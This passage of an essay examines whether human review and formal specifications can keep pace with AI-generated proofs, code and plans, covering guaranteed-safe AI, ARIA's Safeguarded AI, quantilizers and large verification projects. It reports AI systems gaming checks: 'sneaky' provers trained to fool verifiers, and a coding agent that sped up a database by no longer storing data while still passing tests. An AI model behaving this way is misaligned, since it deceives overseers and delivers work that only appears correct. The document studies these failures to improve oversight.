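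But the calculation depends on two unsafe assumptions, that the developer recognises a correct patch on sight and that the list contains one. In the study by Le and colleagues, experienced developers often disagreed about a patch even with the original human fix beside it, which someone repairing a new bug would not have. When every patch on the list is wrong, as was usual for GenProg, reading in random order helps only if the developer rejects them all.

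### Errors that nobody has caught

Almost every faulty specification in the published record is one that somebody noticed. The 291 corrections in *Formal Conjectures* show how many errors reviews caught, but not how many remain. The rate of 14 in 100 is more informative because the researchers chose the statements at random before looking for faults, but it is still a minimum.

Some results also get more human review than others. *Formal Conjectures* requires a person to inspect any apparent solution to an open conjecture, so an error there has a good chance of being found, whereas a program that passes an ordinary contract may go straight into use. Bursuc and colleagues had to go back and read a sample of their verified programs to learn how many met faulty specifications.

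Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found, so a reasonable guess is that the second found half of all the errors, or 15 out of 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, and an error that one person overlooks is often hard for others to see too. The method wouldn't work for the two reviewers in *OpenFrontiers*, because they were looking for different kinds of error.

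Another way to test reviewers is to give them statements with known errors and count how many they find, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues did with their 92 problems. The models they tested missed 9% to 20% of the errors. But most of those errors were known because users had reported them or a later version had corrected them. Errors that nobody has found yet are likely to be harder to spot, so reviewers would probably miss more of them.

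## Does review cost rise as solutions become harder to read?

Someone reviewing a verified result may have to read the specification, the solution, and the argument that the solution meets the specification. All three tend to get longer as solvers take on harder problems, so the effort of review depends on which of them the reviewer can skip.

A sound checker can verify an argument of any length, so the reviewer doesn't have to read it. Someone always has to read the specification, and the reviewer can skip the solution only if the specification covers everything that matters about it.

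### A theorem and a program

Suppose a prover returns a 10,000-line proof of a one-line theorem, and the definitions the theorem uses take up another 50 lines. The reviewer reads the theorem and its definitions, which is 51 lines, and would read the same 51 lines if the proof were 100,000 lines long.

Now suppose a model writes a 1,000-line program with a 20-line contract that covers only part of what the program should do. A verifier can prove that the program meets the contract, but the reviewer must still read the program to find faults that the contract permits. The figures below are invented.

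| Result | Lines to read | Lines to read if the solution is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with 50 lines of definitions | 51 | 51 |
| 1,000-line program, 20-line partial contract | 1,020 | 10,020 |
| 1,000-line program, complete specification half as long | 500 | 5,000 |

The third row is based on the assumption that a complete specification grows in proportion to the program. The second row probably understates the work, because many faults lie in how parts of a program interact. Going from 10 parts to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. In SpecBench, where hidden tests combined features, the largest programs had the worst gaps.

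*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) has examples of both kinds among its 1,054 accepted proofs about Rust programs. One 19-line program has a 412-line proof that its answers are exactly right, so a reviewer who agrees with the specification doesn't need to read the program or the proof. Another program, 67 lines long, sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately. Its 336-line proof shows only that it always returns a result of the right length. A program that returned its input unchanged would meet the same conditions.

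### Putting a Lean proof into prose

People sometimes want to read a proof even when they don't doubt it. After Aristotle proved its result on Erdős problem 728, Nat Sothanaphan rewrote the Lean proof in ordinary mathematical prose in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

Boris Alexeev first ran Aristotle again on its own proof to simplify it. Sothanaphan then worked through many drafts with ChatGPT, which wrote a large fraction of the words, and rewrote parts himself. He checked everything by hand to the standard he would apply to a journal submission. Lean had accepted the formal proof but had not checked the prose, so translation could have introduced mistakes. A table matches each of the 14 lemmas to the corresponding part of the Lean file.

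The readable version helped people see what was new in the proof and how far the method could go. The proof closely resembles earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, who independently suggested using a lemma that also appears in the write-up. Sothanaphan also extracted a more general theorem that covers two other Erdős problems.

Finding out whether Aristotle had proved the intended statement required none of this. Its first proof, announced on 4 January 2026, settled only one reading of the vague original question. People on the Erdős problems forum agreed that this was a partial result and identified the version they thought Erdős had meant, which Aristotle proved two days later. They could judge this by comparing statements, and a proof ten times as long would not have made that harder.

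### Short code and legible reasoning

Machine-discovered code can be unfamiliar but still easy to check. In 2023, Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, which used reinforcement learning to find faster machine-code routines for sorting a few numbers. One of its tricks saves an instruction when sorting three numbers, A, B and C. The usual code puts B and C in order, then calculates the smallest of all three. But B is already no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough.

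A person can follow that explanation, but a user can trust the routine without it. Five numbers have only 541 possible orderings, counting ties. Code that only compares and moves numbers behaves the same way on all inputs with the same ordering, so testing one input per ordering covers every case. Massalin's superoptimizer also produced programs short enough for a person to read. Exhaustive testing and careful reading are both harder for a program of 10,000 lines.

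Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As the provers were trained, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful provers' solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky provers' solutions.

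So a more capable writer can make review easier or harder, depending on what its training rewards. An ordinary coding model isn't explicitly told to fool anyone, but if its reward depends on a reviewer's approval, training also favours wrong solutions that the reviewer misses. The experiment used 2024 models, so the effect may be larger or smaller now. The result for sneaky provers is still a good reason not to treat fluency and clear explanation as evidence that a solution is correct.

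### What happened when developers wrote twice as much

In most software projects, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI, and the company reached it in ten months.

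| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that about two thirds more pull requests received a written human comment than before. But the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve about twice as many without comment.

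Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem, and they may notice fewer problems when they read less. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The study covers just one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

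Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a human review throughout the period. For those with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

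*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got their joint work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people do review AI-written code, it may take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

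These studies measure how much attention reviewers give to code, not how many errors they miss. But they suggest that teams read less of the code when output grows faster than the number of reviewers.

### How long is a complete specification?

If people can't read all the code, one remedy is to write a specification complete enough that they don't have to. Three verified systems give an idea of how long such a specification would be: seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers finished its first correctness proof in 2009; CompCert, a C compiler; and xv6, a teaching kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified with AI agents.

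| System | Program | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | 4,900 lines | about 200,000 lines, including libraries |
| CompCert | about 6,000 lines | about 4,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | 4,627 lines, plus 21,212 for the processor | about 1.6 million lines in total |

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the CompCert figures. The three specifications are between 56% and 70% as long as their programs, not counting xv6's processor model, but they differ in what they cover. CompCert's includes definitions of intermediate languages that its users don't need to trust, while seL4's leaves out the formal model of the C language. Lines in different languages are also hard to compare. seL4's specification was only a third as long as its C code when its developers counted both in the same notation.

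Proofs are far longer. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, seL4's original proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, and the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines by 2015. One study of seL4 and other large projects found that proof length grows with roughly the square of the statement's length, so doubling the statement would roughly quadruple the proof. A computer can check the proof, but reviewing the specification is harder to avoid. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that specification size and code size were significantly related within seL4, so larger programs will probably need longer specifications.

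The xv6 theorem describes what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, even if the computer loses power and restarts. A reviewer would have to read the 1,591 lines that describe this behaviour, another 3,036 that mostly describe the memory and devices, and a 21,212-line processor model. Together these are nearly four times as long as the kernel, but only 1.6% as long as the whole verification project. The processor model is a published standard, so many projects can share the work of reviewing it, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich still found a bug in it.

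AI agents wrote nearly all of the xv6 project's definitions, but most need no human review. For example, the agents wrote about 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions. If one of these specifications were wrong, either the proof would fail or the main theorem would follow anyway. A person has to read only the definitions that give the main theorem its meaning, and a standard command in the proof assistant can list them.

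People who work closely on a specification can also notice faults that no proof would reveal. While specifying xv6's commands, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that asking the kernel to stop process number 0 would instead stop some future process soon after it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but it made the specification look odd, so they fixed the code. Similarly, the first stage of seL4's proof led its developers to make about 300 changes to the specification. If AI agents write both the specification and the proof, people may lose many of these chances to notice faults.

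A short specification can still leave a lot to check. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, describes a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote and verified in four weeks, with 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean. The agents proved that, in a formal model of the computer, the engine never crashes on any input. The proof doesn't cover whether the engine's answers are correct, and an engine that got every sum wrong could still satisfy the theorem, so Ebner tests the answers against those of an established engine.

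### Can AI do the reading?

The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review, though AI reviewers may get better and cheaper along with AI solvers. Of the developers surveyed, 79% had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But 89% also checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid, which gave them more to read.

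Future reviewers may need less supervision, but they could share the solver's blind spots. This happened with SafeJIT, where the same AI agent wrote the proofs and the model of the computer. A processor may keep old instructions in a cache, so an engine that generates new code must clear the cache before running that code. SafeJIT's code ignored the possibility that clearing the cache might fail. The model had no instruction cache, so Lean accepted a proof that the engine was safe. The model also assumed that Linux would only assign memory addresses below 2³⁸. Some systems can use addresses up to 2⁵⁶, but the engine could not store addresses that large correctly.

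Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems within minutes. Once the model of the computer was accurate, the old proofs failed, and the failures showed which code needed fixing. This is a good sign for AI review, but the switch to a different AI model may not be the reason it worked, since the original might have found the same problems if asked to attack the claim.

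Shared blind spots limit how much additional AI reviewers can help. Suppose 2% of errors are invisible to every available AI reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest. One reviewer misses about 22% of all errors, two together miss about 6%, and five miss just over 2%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 2%. If solvers correct most of the visible errors before submitting their work, the invisible ones will make up a larger share of those that remain.

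Comparing a model with the real world can expose assumptions that reviewers share. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model of the computer with an emulator and two processor designs, and found 35 discrepancies. One processor kept running old instructions after the program had changed them, while the emulator did not. They had also assumed in their model that a disk always completes requests in order, but the emulated disk did not. They corrected the disk model and had to update the proofs that relied on it.

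## What does each view predict for guaranteed-safe AI?

In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, people would act only on AI outputs that come with a checked argument for their safety. The equivalent of the empty list would be a plan that nobody wanted but a verifier correctly approved.

### How a plan would pass through the framework

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI planner to decide, hour by hour, which power stations run and which lines carry the power. A plan would go through roughly these steps:

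1. Engineers write a world model of how the grid responds to any plan, including their uncertainty about demand and weather.
2. They write a safety specification in the model's terms, for example that the chance of any line overloading in the next hour must stay below one in a million.
3. The AI planner proposes a plan together with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. The verifier checks the proof. If the check fails, the planner tries again.
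5. The company carries out an accepted plan for a limited time while a monitor compares the real grid with the model's predictions. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over.

An unintended plan can pass verification because of a gap in the specification or an error in the world model. The specification above requires every line to stay within its limit but does not require the company to supply anyone, so a plan that cuts off a whole district at peak demand can pass. Hot lines can carry less, but if the world model treats a line's capacity as constant, a plan that runs every line at 99% of that capacity will pass even in a heatwave.

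The monitor in step 5 helps much more with the second problem. On a hot day, the lines behave differently from the model's predictions, and the monitor can detect the difference, perhaps early enough for the backup controller to step in. In the first problem, the blackout happens exactly as the model predicted, so the monitor has no discrepancy to detect.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

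(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000, which is one reason to approve plans for short periods.

The formula requires an ε that holds for the plans the planner selects, which is harder to establish than one for ordinary operation. Suppose one plan in 1,000 depends on an error in the model, and only one plan in 100 passes the verifier. If every plan that depends on an error passes, those plans make up 10% of the accepted ones. The same effect appeared in the small model, where the unintended share depended on how rare the intended solutions were.

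### What the advocates say about writing specifications

The paper ranks safety specifications by how much safety they would provide. Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize are in the middle. A specification that encodes everything people might want in every context is at the top, but nobody knows how to write one.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world, so defining harmful advice directly requires an extremely detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and reasonable people disagree about some cases.

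Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI suggest two ways to make specifications easier to write. The first is to specify how a whole system should behave, even when nobody can specify its parts. For example, it is hard to define correct recognition of a pedestrian in a camera image, but much easier to require that the car not hit anyone. The second is to choose narrow tasks with nearly exact criteria, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in a permitted location.

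Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are more confident. In *Provably safe systems*, they argue that people can model the behaviour of physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define formal guardrails, and can demand safety proofs from an AI system they don't understand. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes one way to get such proofs. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated tool to extract its algorithm as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Its specification was also unusually easy, since everyone agrees on what addition is.

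### Can anyone model the physical world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that the approach can work outside computers, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, such as the state of a particular human body, and these data are very hard to get. Dickson also finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers have known about for decades. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that some proposals need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

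Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model weakens the guarantee instead of making it false. Second, if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. Third, every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

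The last reply is right, but it shows only that other approaches share the problem. The second is weaker than it seems, because a dangerous AI system's knowledge of the world might be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit. The first is the most useful in practice, but it involves a tradeoff. The paper suggests, for instance, modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring a plan to be safe for all of them. A self-driving car would then have to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians do, within limits. Too narrow a set leaves out the person who runs into the road, while too wide a set makes staying parked the only provably safe plan.

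The paper also concedes part of Dickson's point about data. It notes that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of the idea so far. It began in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

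The programme cancelled £18 million of planned work on training AI models and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the needed capabilities soon. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

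ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Cybersecurity is the first goal, and energy, transport and medical devices are later ones. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, Ammann suggests that researchers may need to verify consistency instead of correctness, which partly agrees with Dickson's position.

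Ammann also writes that, as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells formal verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also see the bottleneck moving to specifications and models as proofs become easier to produce.

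### The two sets of predictions

In this section, the "loophole view" is that stronger search will produce unintended solutions faster than people can remove them, and the "review view" is that people and automated checks will keep up. The table shows what each view implies for guaranteed-safe AI. These implications are inferences, not published forecasts.

| Question | Loophole view | Review view |
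|---|---|---|
| What happens to the unintended share with a stronger planner and the same specification? | It rises, even after review, and rises fastest where the planner also maximizes a score | It may rise before review, but stays flat or falls afterwards |
| Do repairs to a specification run out? | No, except in narrow domains: each repair diverts the planner to the nearest plan it missed | Yes: repairs get rarer, and later planners inherit them |
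| What does human review cost per decision? | It rises, because people have to read the plans as well as the specification | It falls, because one reviewed specification covers many decisions |
| Which domains succeed first? | Software and hardware, with little progress beyond them | Software and hardware, then power grids, transport and medical devices |
| What does the first serious failure look like? | A valid proof, a specification that experts had approved, and a harmful plan that looked normal | A skipped check, an outdated model or a gap that someone had already reported |

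Both views expect success in software, so success there would not show which is right. The time people spend on review would be more informative. If experts spend 500 hours on a specification that then covers 100,000 decisions, that is 18 seconds per decision. If someone also has to read every plan for ten minutes, the total rises by nearly 17,000 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the first pattern, in which much of the safety work serves many later systems.

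In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes an everyday case for the review view by preferring AI-written code with a checked proof to handwritten code. The argument is persuasive about proofs, but it leaves open whether reviewers can keep up with specifications for systems as complicated as a power grid.

After a serious failure, investigators could give the old specification to experts who had not heard what went wrong. The failure would fit the review view if most of them found the gap within a few hours, and the loophole view if they approved the specification again.

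### Reasons to expect worse results than in software

The record from program repair, compilers and theorem proving comes from settings that are more forgiving than the physical world in several ways.

Superoptimization and counterexample-guided synthesis had a reference program to compare with, but nobody has one that correctly judges a plan for a power grid. Engineers can simulate the plan, but a simulation that uses the same world model as the verifier will repeat that model's errors.

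Most of the mistakes also did little harm. Until contributors to *Formal Conjectures* fixed a misformalization, the worst outcome was usually a proof of the wrong theorem. The review view relies on people finding and fixing errors this way. That is much less reassuring if people discover an error only after a pathogen has been released, because the fix then protects only against later releases.

Planners will often have a score to maximize in addition to a safety specification to satisfy. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests but was useless. Dalrymple and colleagues try to limit this danger by requiring that a safety specification can be satisfied completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. But the electricity company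 wants the cheapest safe plan, and cutting off a district is cheap. Ranking the safe plans by cost is the kind of scored search that did worst in the small model.

### Reasons to expect better results

Safety specifications can be deliberately too strict, because rejecting some good plans is often acceptable. If the grid specification limits every line to 80% of its rated capacity, the plan stays safe even when the model overestimates capacity by a fifth of the rated value. The company pays for this margin every hour in more expensive power, so competitors who leave it out have an advantage.

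Operators can also reject everything. In the small model's mix of easy and hard tasks, giving up after 50 draws per task instead of 1,000 would have cut wrong answers from 721 to about 139, and right ones only from 915 to about 907. An unsolved task earns no credit on a benchmark, but a grid operator without a new plan can keep using yesterday's. Some systems, such as a self-driving car in traffic, have no safe way to do nothing, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller for them.

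Narrow domains help most, but DNA synthesis shows their limits. The paper mentions synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If that means refusing any sequence on a list, the specification requires only text matching, not a model of biology. But a strong designer could then look for an unlisted sequence that works the same way. Extending the specification to everything that could be used to make a pathogen would close that gap, but it would require biological knowledge that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds say nobody has.

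### Limiting how hard the planner optimizes

People who expect that there will always be more loopholes to find tend to favour weaker optimization. The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, due to Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to maximizers, which can return unintended solutions when their goal leaves out something people care about. The abstract gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

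A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as the plans that experienced human operators would write. It ranks those plans by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its probability under γ. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any harm c that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under γ

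Suppose one human plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster. With q = 1%, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most 1% of the time, even if every disastrous plan is near the top of the ranking. A maximizer has no such limit, because a strong enough one will always choose a disastrous plan if that plan has the highest score.

The bound's great advantage is that it doesn't require a list of loopholes. It also covers the searches in the small model. A search that draws plans from γ until one passes a verifier multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/p, where p is the fraction of plans that pass. If the company then picks at random from the best tenth of the passing plans, the limit becomes 10/p. If one plan in 50 passes, that limit is 500, so a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster could rise to one in 20. These are worst cases, since a good verifier removes many bad plans. But the guarantee gets weaker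 as the specification gets harder to meet, which is when people most want help from an AI system.

The bound has other weaknesses. It applies to each decision separately, so 1,000 decisions at a 1% risk each could produce ten disasters. If ordinary human plans carry a tiny chance of an astronomically large harm, the average harm under γ is already large, and a limit of 100 times that average offers little protection. A quantilizer also can't do much better than the best human plans, so it would be a poor choice for finding a new drug.

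A related remedy is to require solutions to stay close to something known to be good. The repair tool Angelix made fewer wrong patches by staying close to the programmer's original code. For the grid, a rule might let each plan change only a few power stations from a plan that has already worked. That would rule out most strange plans but also most big improvements, and an old plan may stop being safe when conditions change.

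### Finding the loopholes first

The review view implies that strong optimization should be used to test the specification before anyone relies on it. Before the grid planner goes into service, the company would run an equally strong search for a plan that meets the specification but that the engineers would reject. Within minutes, the search would probably find the plan to cut off the district. The engineers would then require a minimum supply and run the search again. Well-separation checks for controllers and AlphaProof's attempts on *Formal Conjectures* work in much the same way.

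This works only if someone can recognise the bad plans that the search finds, and if the search is at least as strong as the planner will be. A planner upgrade should therefore trigger a new search, even if the specification hasn't changed.

Several teams could also write specifications independently, and a plan would have to satisfy all of them. A bad plan would then pass only if every team overlooked the same fault. Suppose each specification rejects 80% of bad plans and accepts 90% of good ones, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring a plan to satisfy three specifications instead of one would reduce the share of bad plans that pass from 20% to 0.8%, but it would also reduce the share of good plans that pass from 90% to 73%.

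As with AI reviewers and Lean kernels, though, the misses are usually related, and a strong planner can search for plans that exploit a different gap in each specification. Disagreement between the specifications may be more useful than the combined filter. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications differ, which gives reviewers a short list of plans to check instead of two long documents to compare.

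### A present test: 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the largest verification project of this kind so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presents Claude's proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to some of the library's functions. Software converted the existing tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs and show that each exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes,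 whereas a fuzzer can test only a sample of those inputs.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. Developers had also written the fuzz tests for ordinary testing, so Claude did not choose what to prove. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. These results fit the review view well.

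The project's proofs hold in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) or faulty hardware. The guarantee also excludes library functions that no fuzz test calls. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, which Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls notably harder to model, though the x86 project has now produced a proof for a complete program.

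The specified property may also cover only part of what the software should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A decompression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would satisfy its no-crash specification. The team proved a stronger property for the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, showing that the code follows the published standard.

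They also used Claude to write an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. They then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython, the standard version of Python. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. This kind of comparison is an excellent way to detect a faulty specification, but it depends on having CPython to compare with.

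For the 123 libraries, Claude mostly had to prove things about existing code, so it had little room to return an unintended solution. Its bug fixes were the exception, because a fix can stop a crash by disabling a feature, as many of GenProg's patches did. A planner in a guaranteed-safe system would have far more freedom. A closer test would be to ask a model to write new libraries from the same 239 no-crash specifications, reward it for speed, and count how many of the libraries do anything useful. The count matters because a library that rejects every input would meet the specifications and run very fast.
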